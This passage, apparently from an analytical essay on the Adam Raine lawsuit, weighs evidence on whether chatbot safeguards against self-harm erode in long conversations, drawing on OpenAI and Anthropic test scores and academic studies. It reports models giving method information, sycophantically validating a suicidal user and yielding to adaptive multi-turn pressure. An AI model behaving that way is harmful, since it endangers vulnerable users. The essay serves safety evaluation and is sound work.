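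The firm attributes GPT-4o's lower score to the longer conversations, but OpenAI had also made the test harder in other ways. OpenAI introduced the newer test in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), where it wrote that it had designed the conversations to be more challenging and expected lower scores. It wanted a harder test because its recent models were getting nearly everything right on the old one.

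The way OpenAI chose the conversations may have counted against GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) that it had built the test around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, so some of those cases may well have been its own failures. Including them would make its score lower than it would be on a typical set of conversations, even if the model had not become any worse.

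The gap probably doesn't arise because longer conversations give the model more chances to fail. OpenAI says that in its standard tests it grades only the final reply in each conversation. If it graded the 2025 test the same way, the gap comes from some mixture of length and difficulty, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI could fairly easily separate the effect of the earlier turns from the difficulty of the last message by giving GPT-4o the last message of each test conversation on its own. If the model still scored about 75 percent, the messages themselves were hard and the earlier turns mattered little. If it scored 98 percent, the earlier turns caused most of the failures. Some last messages would make no sense alone, and OpenAI would have to leave those out or reword them.

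The table more strongly supports a different criticism of OpenAI, that its older, standard test missed a serious weakness in the model most ChatGPT users were talking to, whether or not that weakness grew with length. Every model in the newer test faced the same kind of conversation, so length and difficulty can't explain the differences between them. On instructions, GPT-4o failed 26.5 percent of the time, against 9 to 10 percent for the other three. The older test had put it level with o4-mini and ahead of both gpt-oss models.

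A separate question is whether OpenAI knew of the weakness while Adam was alive. The firm says OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts". By February 2025 at the latest, OpenAI was also using real conversations. To test its GPT-4.5 model, it used WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, and selected the 200 in each category whose last user message had the highest moderation score. This method favors conversations that end with a blatantly dangerous message over those in which the danger builds gradually. Its use for GPT-4.5 is also weak evidence of how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o nine months earlier.

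### Telling exposure from erosion

If each reply has a constant 0.1 percent risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure grows from about 26 percent over 300 replies to 95 percent over 3,000. At the rate the family's lawyers give for March, 200 messages a day, Adam would have received 3,000 replies in 15 days.

If the safeguards erode, each reply has its own risk, and the chance of at least one failure in *n* replies becomes

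1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

where *p*₁ is the risk in the first reply, *p*₂ the risk in the second, and so on. Suppose that the risk starts near zero and rises in a straight line to 0.2 percent at the 300th reply. The average is then 0.1 percent, and the chance of at least one failure over the whole conversation is again about 26 percent. Someone who knew only how many 300-turn conversations had gone wrong could not tell this model from the steady one.

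The two models behave very differently when conversation length changes. The table below gives the average number of bad replies per 3,000, assuming the rising risk keeps increasing at the same rate and resets to its starting level in each new conversation.

| How a user divides 3,000 replies | Bad replies, constant risk | Bad replies, rising risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 conversations of 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
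| 10 conversations of 300 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 conversation of 3,000 | 3 | 30 |

How a user divides replies among conversations doesn't matter if the risk of a bad reply is constant. If the risk rises as a conversation goes on, one very long conversation produces a hundred times as many bad replies as a hundred short ones with the same total number of replies.

The two models also fail at different points in a conversation. Over 300 turns, the steady model gives half of its bad replies in the first 150, while the eroding model gives only a quarter of them there. A researcher would need roughly 25 bad replies to tell these patterns apart with reasonable confidence. At one failure in a thousand replies, that means grading about 25,000 replies, or more than 80 conversations of 300 turns each. The messages would also have to be equally dangerous throughout, which the researcher can ensure by asking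 the same question at different points, as some academic experiments do.

For a user like Adam, 0.1 percent may be far too low. According to the family's lawyers, about 22 of his messages a day contained self-harm language in March. If one in ten of those was as difficult as the conversations in OpenAI's newer test, GPT-4o's failure rate of 26.5 percent would have meant about four bad replies a week, even if its safeguards never weakened. One in ten is a guess, but failures would have been rare only if the true share was much lower. Edelson PC presents GPT-4o's score on that test as evidence of a breakdown in long conversations, but the score is also evidence that GPT-4o could have failed Adam often without getting worse as conversations went on.

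### Anthropic's scores

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a more detailed comparison in December 2025. It tested the models on individual messages, on conversations of several turns, and on real conversations that had already begun to go badly. It ran all three tests without the standing instructions Claude normally receives, so the scores reflect the models' training. Opus 4.1 is the oldest model in the table.

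| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn conversations | Continued real conversations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The models perform almost identically on single messages, but the best and worst are 30 percentage points apart in multi-turn conversations. As with GPT-4o, a developer who relied on single-message tests would have had little reason to worry about Opus 4.1.

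The two columns use different standards, so the drop from the first to the second is not strong evidence that safeguards weaken. The single messages in the table involved clear risk, such as a request for methods from someone in crisis. The multi-turn test mixed urgent and less urgent situations, and Anthropic also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources "without being overbearing". A model could lose points there for being too cautious, which would not mean that its safeguards had weakened.

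Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail, which could account for much of the drop. Anthropic reports the percentage of multi-turn scenarios in which the model responded appropriately. If one bad reply was enough to fail a scenario, and each scenario had 15 independent replies with the same failure rate as single messages, Opus 4.1 would pass 65 percent of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 82 percent and Opus 4.5 81 percent. The actual scores were 56, 78 and 86 percent. The match is rough, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of turns, but scores can drop like this even if the last reply is as safe as the first.

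The third test more directly measures how a conversation's history affects the next reply. Anthropic took conversations that users of older Claude models had shared through a feedback button, and had newer models continue them from the middle. The new model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, even if they were poor. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately only 36 percent of the time in this test.

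If the same thing happened in ChatGPT, an early lapse would have made later ones more likely. On April 11, for example, the model's input may have included its earlier answers to technical questions, if Adam was still in the same conversation. This effect depends more on what the model has already written than on the number of turns. A very long conversation could contain no bad reply to imitate, and a bad reply could also appear as early as the third turn.

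Still, Anthropic did not report how the models answered the same final messages without the earlier conversation. The conversations were real exchanges with people in distress, and some of the messages were probably harder to answer well than any in the single-message test. The 36 percent figure is good evidence that Opus 4.1 recovered poorly from a bad start, but it doesn't measure how much of the difficulty came from that start.

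Opus 4.5 did better on these conversations than on the ordinary multi-turn test. A developer can evidently reduce the influence of earlier replies, at least for self-harm. Results were worse on Anthropic's related test for sycophancy, where Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 16.5 percent. Anthropic had not selected those conversations for bad replies, so some may have contained little to correct. But it acknowledged "significant room for improvement" and saw a trade-off between warmth and the willingness to disagree. The smaller Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, corrected course 37 percent of the time, though users sometimes found its pushback excessive.

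Newer models have not improved on every measure. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it largely addressed by changing Claude's standing instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In multi-turn tests across all kinds of harm, it did about as well as Mythos 5. Performance on single requests can evidently change from one model to the next without a matching change in conversations.

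### OpenAI's simulated conversations

In a test built from a fixed conversation, the user's messages stay the same no matter how the model would have replied. A model that would have calmed the user down at the second turn still gets the same desperate message at the tenth. In March 2026, with GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI began reporting results from conversations in which a simulated user responds to each reply and tries to draw out a bad one. OpenAI grades every reply in these conversations instead of only the last.

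GPT-5.3 Instant scored 89.5 percent on self-harm in fixed conversations and 91.1 percent in evolving ones. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published two months later, the newer model scored 87.8 and 91.3 percent. The higher scores for evolving conversations don't mean that these are easier, because they include early replies, when the user may not yet have asked for anything dangerous, while the fixed score depends only on the last reply.

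Small differences between scores mean little. OpenAI scored GPT-5.2 Instant at 92.0 percent on the evolving self-harm test in March and at 97.6 percent in May. The company warns that such values vary and that they come from the latest version of each model. It also says that the failure rates do not represent ordinary use, because it chose the cases for their difficulty. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's score for self-harm intent rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent with the October 2025 update, but for the same reason, this improvement is not a direct measure of a user's risk.

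A score for each reply can also make a conversation look safer than it is. If 91.3 percent of replies comply and failures are independent, a conversation with ten replies has a 60 percent chance of containing at least one violation. Failures probably aren't independent, since a model that has given one bad answer is more likely to give another. Fewer conversations would then go wrong, but those that did would contain more bad replies.

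OpenAI grades every reply, so it has nearly all the data needed to check whether safeguards weaken during a conversation. It could publish the failure rate at the 5th, 20th and 100th turn, if its simulations run that long, but in these cards it gives one average for the whole conversation. An average can hide a late decline. A model that answered 18 messages safely and the last two unsafely would score 90 percent, the same as one that gave two unsafe replies at random points.

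The evolving tests sometimes catch problems that the fixed ones miss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on self-harm as the model it replaced in fixed conversations, but significantly worse in simulated ones. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, which is somewhat reassuring because simulated users are unusually persistent. But conversations about suicide are a tiny share of ChatGPT's traffic, and very long ones must be rarer still, so a problem confined to them could be hard to detect in a live trial.

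OpenAI has also begun testing for danger that no single message reveals. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent becomes clear only from the context. OpenAI ran them with and without a system that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reported significant gains over earlier models. This test would have been valuable for some of Adam's more ambiguous messages, but his most alarming ones were clear, and ChatGPT replied badly even after it had understood them.

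### The length of test conversations

Neither company says how many turns its self-harm tests have. OpenAI describes its simulations as "extended conversations" and refers to "long exchanges". Anthropic is a little more specific about its sycophancy audit, in which one Claude model plays the user across "dozens of exchanges".

The complaint's figures for March, 200 messages and 3.7 hours a day, come to about 54 messages an hour, so Adam would have reached the length of a 50-turn test in less than an hour. If his conversations ran to several hundred turns, a test of that length would cover only the beginning of them.

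A longer simulation would not fully solve the problem, because the simulated user has to deteriorate faster than Adam did. He went from writing about numbness to planning his death over roughly five months, with thousands of messages about other things in between. A test that compresses this into 50 turns makes the change abrupt and may make it easier for the model to detect. Such a test also leaves out ChatGPT's saved memory.

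The published tests also did not account for Adam's age. OpenAI first reported dedicated tests for users under 18, covering self-harm among other subjects, in August 2026. The company can still run GPT-4o, the model Adam used, through its newer simulations, but the scores it published in March and May 2026 go back only to GPT-5.1.

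## Controlled experiments on long conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published tests that show how their models answer the same message about self-harm after different amounts of earlier conversation, but a few academic teams have run similar tests. Their results suggest that a longer history makes some models less protective, but the effect is moderate and depends on the model and the kind of reply. In most other studies, the user grows more desperate as the conversation goes on, so the results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of more desperate messages.

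### Instructions, tasks and documents

Work on this question began outside mental health. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave chatbots standing instructions and had them talk to each other. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task. When a simulated user supplied the requirements gradually over several turns, the models scored 39 percent lower on average than when they received everything in one message. Most of the drop came from the models becoming less reliable rather than less able, and a model that went wrong did not recover.

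These results apply only partly to conversations about suicide. Standing instructions are text at the start of a conversation and may lose influence as the conversation grows, whereas safety training shapes the model's weights, which don't change during the conversation. The second result is closer to Adam's situation, because he also revealed important information gradually.

Newer models still have this weakness, but it may be possible to train it away. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) write in *Found in Conversation* that even leading models do worse when information arrives over several turns. Their training method brought small open models to between 92 and 100 percent of their single-message performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models do worse because they misread what the user wants, not because they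 lose ability. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models kept track of key facts and instructions through a very long conversation full of irrelevant material, so simple forgetting seems an unlikely cause.

*LongSafety* (2025), an early safety test, included GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It paired instructions with documents of different lengths and measured how often the replies were safe. Meta's Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the documents grew. GPT-4o became much less safe with the first 500 words, then barely changed as the documents grew longer.

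If GPT-4o behaves the same way in conversation, it would lose most of its safety within a few turns and little more over the following months. That would fit the early failures in Adam's logs better than a slow decline would. But the researchers built the shorter documents from the most relevant passages, so the longer ones added mostly less relevant text, whereas a conversation that returns to suicide every day keeps adding relevant text.

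### The same messages with more history

In the most direct test, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They cut the logs into excerpts of up to 20 messages and had other models write a new reply to each user message. They then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation placed before each excerpt.

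When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0 percent of replies to the short excerpts failed to discourage self-harm. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the failure rate to 41.1 percent. The safeguards therefore weakened with length, but only to a limited extent, because nearly three quarters of the failures in the longer conversations would have occurred in the short excerpts too. The choice of model mattered more. In the short excerpts, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2 percent of the relevant replies, compared with only 13.2 percent for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

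Moore and colleagues found that for every 100 extra messages, replies that professed a bond with the user became about 6 percentage points more common, and replies that discouraged harm became about 4 points less common. They found no clear change in sycophancy or in replies that facilitated harm. These estimates account for how often the chatbot had behaved the same way earlier in the conversation, so length seems to have an effect beyond making the chatbot imitate its previous replies.

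In Adam's conversations, the safeguards failed in a different order. ChatGPT gave him information about methods by January but still recommended medical attention in April. If length mainly weakens encouragement and strengthens the appearance of a relationship, it would explain the replies that drew him away from his family better than it explains the technical answers. This inference is tentative because the researchers chart the effects of length for GPT-5.4, which facilitated harm in fewer than 1 percent of replies. GPT-4o did so in 6.7 percent, so a change with length might be easier to see there.

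The results have other limitations. The two self-harm figures may not come from exactly the same user messages, because only excerpts from deep within a conversation have 350 messages before them. GPT-5.1 graded the replies, using a method that had matched human judgments 77.9 percent of the time. The newer models also had to continue conversations in which GPT-4o had written most of the earlier replies, and their own replies might never have led to that point.

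The experiment may also understate the problem in ChatGPT itself. When the researchers reran the same conversations with GPT-4o, it facilitated harm in 6.7 percent of replies, compared with 11.7 percent for the original chatbots. They expected some improvement because they had chosen conversations that went badly. But they also suggest that the original products had features missing from the test, such as saved memory and the company's standing instructions.

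*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) also varied the amount of conversation history. It tested models on the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns of a simulated conversation with a user who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower.

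### Live chats and single messages

For *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote eight five-message scripts in which a user's risk of suicide gradually becomes clear. They entered the scripts into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in three ways. In the first, each message arrived alone in a new conversation. In the second, the chatbot received all the user's messages so far in a single prompt, with an instruction to consider everything. The third was an ordinary live conversation. Two trained raters judged whether each reply directed the user to suitable help in time, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

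| Condition | Scripts with timely, suitable help | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each message alone | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| All messages gathered in one prompt | 21 of 24 | 87.5% |
| Live conversation | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |

The live conversation contained everything the user had disclosed, yet it produced only slightly more timely help than isolated messages did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The chatbots could evidently recognize the pattern when someone laid it out and told them to look for it. By the third message, the first that experts considered a meaningful warning sign, suitable help had appeared in 11 of the 24 prompts that gathered the messages together, but in only one live conversation.

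This is a different problem from erosion, because the live chats were no worse overall than the isolated messages. More information about the user did little to improve the chatbots' responses. For someone like Adam, that could matter as much as a decline, since his earlier statements should have made ChatGPT more careful.

The three chatbots also differed greatly. Doubao's rate was 87.5 percentage points lower in live conversation than with gathered prompts, while the rate for ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, was 12.5 points higher, a difference of one script out of the eight used per chatbot. The gathered prompts differed from the live chats in several ways, including the added instruction, so the study cannot show which of these caused the gap in results. The gathered prompts may also have made the chatbots overcautious. In four further scripts about people who were distressed but not suicidal,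 the chatbots wrongly suspected suicide in 21.7 percent of replies to gathered prompts and 11.7 percent of replies to isolated messages.

### Models that respond better later

A longer conversation can also make danger easier to recognize. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, in late 2025. The messages came from a fictional user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated every reply. Eleven models eventually treated the user's experiences as a possible mental health problem, and most of those continued to do so.

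GPT-4o was slow to respond in this way, first doing so on day 22 and then consistently from day 25. Claude Haiku 4.5 took three days, while four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did. The messages became more alarming over the month, so the improvement does not prove that a longer history helped. But it is evidence against the idea that 30 turns are enough to weaken any model's judgment.

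Models did not always protect the user after identifying the problem. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the user as unwell from day 21 but never advised him to step away from the chatbot. ChatGPT's replies on Adam's last night showed a similar gap between identifying the problem and protecting him.

Results from two models, however, are weak evidence that safeguards fade over a long conversation. Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each mentioned professional help once, on day 3, and did not repeat it as the user got worse. This resembles Matthew Raine's description of warnings that eventually stopped. But Sterna and colleagues ran the script only once per model, so a single early referral could be chance.

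*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that an added safety system designed to detect risk across a conversation showed no significant decline in performance between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. The result suggests that such systems can keep working as a conversation grows, at least over this short range, but it provides little evidence about a chatbot on its own.

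### Simulated patients

Most recent experiments use one AI model to play a troubled user and another to grade the replies. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to play 50 invented patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. When the patients followed a planned escalation, the chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3 percent of conversations, on average at turn 9.2, a pattern the researchers describe as gradual erosion.

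Long conversations would produce many such breaches simply by giving the model more chances to fail. A model with a constant risk would reach 87.3 percent within 20 turns if it failed in about 10 percent of replies, and its first failure would come at turn 7.3 on average. The actual failures came later than that, so the risk probably rose during the conversation. But the patients were also pushing harder by then, as the plan required.

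In a second version of the experiment, the simulated patients adapted to each reply and pressed on any weakness. The overall failure rate was almost the same, at 88 percent, but the first failure came at turn 4.6 on average, compared with about turn 7.2 if the risk had been constant. In the first version, the same chatbots had failed later than a constant risk would imply, so the timing of failure depended on how the user behaved.

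The failures were also mostly unlike those in Adam's case. About half were excessive reassurance, such as promising an anxious patient that everything would definitely be fine, and approval of self-harm was less common. Cheng and colleagues ended each conversation at the first breach, so their results can't show whether a chatbot would have recovered or kept getting worse.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) graded every reply in 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis, and nine chatbots responded, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. On average, the replies became more concerning as conversations continued. The rise was steep for users with mania or psychosis and more gradual for those with depression. Some conversations stayed safe throughout,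 and in others the replies became concerning and then improved. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

Here too, the simulated user was trying to provoke a failure, which makes the later messages harder to answer safely. But the researchers also tested what caused the bad replies by replacing the first seriously concerning reply in each of 482 conversations with a safer one and letting the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was safer, and the benefit lasted for at least five turns, though it averaged only about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Replacing the user's preceding message with a calmer one had an effect roughly four times as large, relative to how much the results varied.

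A bad reply can therefore make later ones worse, which is one way a long conversation could weaken safeguards. But the user's latest message has a larger effect. If the same holds for GPT-4o, much of the deterioration in Adam's conversations may have come from his own messages becoming more serious.

A conversation's content can also matter more than its length. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) tested models on pairs of 16-turn conversations, designed so that the user was equally distressed in both but held a delusional belief in only one. When the user held the belief, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusional content in fewer than 5 percent of turns, Llama 3.3 in 41 percent, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 percent. Without the belief, every model did so in fewer than 6 percent of turns.

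The weaker models also became much less likely to refer the user to help when a delusion was involved, even though they recognized the distress about as often. Aquilina and colleagues found that these failures followed the model's growing acceptance of the user's premises and were not linked to emotional warmth. Adam's conversations were not about a delusion in this sense, but ChatGPT accepted some of his premises, including that his reasoning about when to die made sense. A long conversation gives a model more opportunities to do this.

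### Tests made for suicide risk

AI developers, clinicians and suicide prevention experts together designed VERA-MH, the best-documented public test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 fictional users, ten of whom have no suicidal thoughts and serve as a comparison group. An AI model plays each user in conversations of up to 30 turns. Another model then answers up to 35 questions about the conversation, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicide and whether it guided the user to a person who could help.

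Clinicians have checked this grading. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), they rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each limited to 20 turns or 4,000 words. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the AI grader agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. The 27 clinicians who checked replies for Weilnhammer and colleagues agreed with each other much less, with a correlation of 0.41. The two statistics are not directly comparable, but clinicians probably judge more consistently when they answer narrow yes-or-no questions than when they give a general rating of concern.

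VERA-MH is better suited to comparing chatbots than to studying how their safeguards weaken during a conversation. Each conversation gets one rating for each area of safety, so a chatbot that did well for 20 turns and then failed could receive the same rating as one that failed immediately. The conversations also appear to be short, averaging only 10 to 13 replies based on the team's message counts, if it ran the 200 conversations per model that it recommends. Many of the simulated users left early, apparently out of frustration, whereas Adam kept talking to ChatGPT. Chatbots that keep users talking may need a different test.

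*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a design that could show more clearly whether safeguards weaken during a conversation. An AI grader rates the danger in each user message on a five-level scale, and separately rates whether the chatbot's reply was appropriate for that level of danger. With enough 20-turn conversations, researchers could compare replies to equally serious messages at the beginning and end.

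### How closely the experiments resemble real use

| Study | Length | Who wrote the user's messages | Who graded the replies | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Up to 20 messages, then 350 more | 18 real users | AI | Amount of history |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Up to 116 turns | Simulated user | Researchers | Amount of history |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 5 turns | Researchers | Trained raters | How the chatbot received the history |
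| Sterna and colleagues | 30 turns | Researchers | Psychology students | Model only |
| Cheng and colleagues | Up to 20 turns | AI | AI | User's strategy |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Up to 10 turns | AI | AI, checked by clinicians | User's condition and aims |
| Aquilina and colleagues | 16 turns | AI | AI, checked by trained annotators | Presence of a delusion |
| Belli and colleagues | Up to 30 turns | AI | AI, checked by clinicians | Model and user profile |

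The two studies that varied the amount of history also used the longest conversations, but the user's messages were fixed in both, so a good reply could not change what the user wrote next. Simulated users can react to replies, but nobody knows how closely they resemble a real person in crisis. *AI Psychosis* (2026) aimed for more realism by basing its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts and running each conversation for 34 turns.

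A grader who has read the whole conversation may judge the last reply more harshly because of the earlier ones, which could be mistaken for a weakening of safeguards. To avoid this, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) gave its AI grader a description of the user's situation but hid the earlier exchanges. This method can miss failures, because a reply that seems harmless alone may be the tenth in a row to ignore a warning. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a commentary on chatbot safety tests, argues against grading single replies because doing so misses the points at which pressure builds.

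The test setting also matters. Weilnhammer and colleagues, like Belli and colleagues, tested models through companies' interfaces for software developers, without the additional safeguards and memory of the consumer products. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) directly compares the two settings in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Liu, Chen and colleagues used the consumer products but turned off saved memory, which Adam allegedly left on.

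All of these conversations are short compared with Adam Raine's. The 350 extra messages in the longest test, counting both sides, amount to less than one day of his use in March by his family's figures. Longer tests are difficult for practical reasons. Moore and colleagues could not reliably remove personal details from longer logs, and did not release that data. Longer tests also require much more computation, because a model processes all the earlier text again each time it replies. A conversation with 300 replies requires about 500 times as much processing of earlier text as one with 13, if the messages are equally long.

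## Why safety behavior might weaken with length

When OpenAI wrote that safety training may degrade in long conversations, it did not give a cause. Researchers have proposed several causes but have tested them mostly on models other than GPT-4o. Some would stop as soon as a user opened a new chat, while others could build up over months, as Adam's use of ChatGPT did.

### Earlier concessions

A model's input includes its own earlier replies. In the text it learned from, a speaker who has just agreed to something usually keeps agreeing, so one concession makes the next more likely. Something similar happens within a single reply. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), safety training mostly changes the first few words, because the rest of a refusal follows from its opening and leaves the model little to learn.

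*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes experiments in which a simulated user tried throughout to provoke harmful replies, in conversations of up to 101 messages. Almost all the replies were safe at the start, but only about 45 percent were safe by the 11th message, and one of Google's Gemma models fell to 15 percent in the longer conversations. The researchers note that earlier requests and partial concessions stay in the text and may influence later replies, but they do not claim that this is the only cause.

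If concessions do encourage more concessions, sudden failures can look like a gradual decline. Suppose that each reply has a 1 percent risk of being bad until the first bad one, and a 30 percent risk from then on. Averaged over many conversations, the risk in the *n*th reply is

0.01 + 0.29 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ⁻¹)

which comes to 1 percent in the first reply, 12 percent in the 50th and 26 percent in the 200th. The average climbs smoothly, although in each conversation the safeguards give way at a single point.

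If ChatGPT tends to repeat the pattern of its earlier replies, Adam's logs should show a clear change for the worse after some first bad reply. The March 21 exchange fits only partly, because ChatGPT answered his first question but resisted his second. It also recommended medical attention on April 4, after weeks of dangerous replies, so its earlier concessions did not fully determine its later behavior. The same tendency can also protect users, because a conversation full of refusals makes another refusal more likely.

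### Diluted attention and short training examples

A model processes text in tokens, each equal to about three-quarters of an English word. To choose the next token, it assigns a weight to every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. If the weights were equal, 500 tokens of instructions would have half the total in a text of 1,000 tokens and 1.6 percent in a text of 32,000. Trained models give instructions extra weight, so the drop is less steep. Li and colleagues proposed this "attention decay" as a reason for the drift in their experiment. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later research in which several kinds of model followed instructions less and less as conversations grew.

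Trained refusals and referrals do not compete with the conversation for attention in this way. As standing instructions lose influence, a model should revert to its trained behavior. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports this pattern over 100 turns. Models instructed to be sarcastic became less hostile, and models instructed to be cold became warmer and more humanlike. If GPT-4o behaves the same way, a long conversation would have moved it toward its default warmth without weakening its trained refusals.

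The trained refusals could weaken because a model learns to refuse from examples and may not refuse in situations that look very different from them. If most of the examples were short, with the danger plain in the last message, they would have prepared GPT-4o poorly for a conversation that moved for hours between jokes, schoolwork and despair. OpenAI has not published the length of its training conversations, so this remains a plausible guess.

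There is some indirect evidence that short training examples are the problem. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that a model's internal representations of harmful content shift during a conversation and often stop matching those from single prompts. Extra training on conversations that reveal information gradually also restored most of the performance that small models had lost on ordinary tasks. If short examples were the problem, Adam's risk would have depended on how unusual a conversation was compared with the training examples, and newer models could do better simply from training on longer conversations.

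### Training on user approval

People tend to like replies that agree with them, so a developer who trains a model on users' reactions may teach it to agree too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened to GPT-4o. In training, software scored the model's replies on criteria such as accuracy, safety and whether users liked them. For one update, the company added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main score, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new version validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

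That update came too late to affect Adam, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, 2025, four days after the rollout began. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's statement about the withdrawn update, admits that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies. Edelson PC quotes this admission as if it described the model Adam used. OpenAI then restored an earlier version that it called "more balanced", presumably the one from March 27, which Adam had used for the last two weeks of his life.

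The episode is still relevant to his case. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but that none of its tests before release specifically tracked it. The company had also used thumbs-up ratings to compare new versions with old ones before it started training on those ratings. An earlier version could therefore have been too agreeable without OpenAI measuring the problem.

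But a habit learned in training is present from the first message. It would explain both why ChatGPT called an "escape hatch" comforting in December and why it praised Adam's reasoning in April. The evidence is mixed on whether the habit grows during a conversation. A research assistant who rated replies for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* wrote that GPT-4o "would become more and more sycophantic", but Moore and colleagues found no clear change in sycophancy with length.

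### Persona drift

A language model trained only to predict text can continue it in the voice of almost any character. Further training makes one character, a helpful and harmless assistant, the default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes an argument that developers never fully define this character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. If caution is partly a trait of the assistant character, a conversation that shifts the model toward another character could make the model less safe.

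In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, they wrote five versions of the instructions and asked 240 questions under each, which produced 1,200 replies. They discarded replies where the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the activations from the rest to get one point per role. They found the point for the model's ordinary replies in the same way.

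The roles differed most along one direction, which was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near one end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were near the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis with a simple subtraction:

*v* = average activation of the default assistant − average activation of the fully played roles

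A reply's position on this axis shows how closely the model resembles its usual assistant. The axis also affects behavior. When the researchers pushed the activations toward the assistant end, the models gave fewer harmful replies to prompts that assigned them a dangerous role. Pushing the other way made the models more likely to claim to be someone else.

Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users to find out which conversations move a model along the axis. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to their default when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

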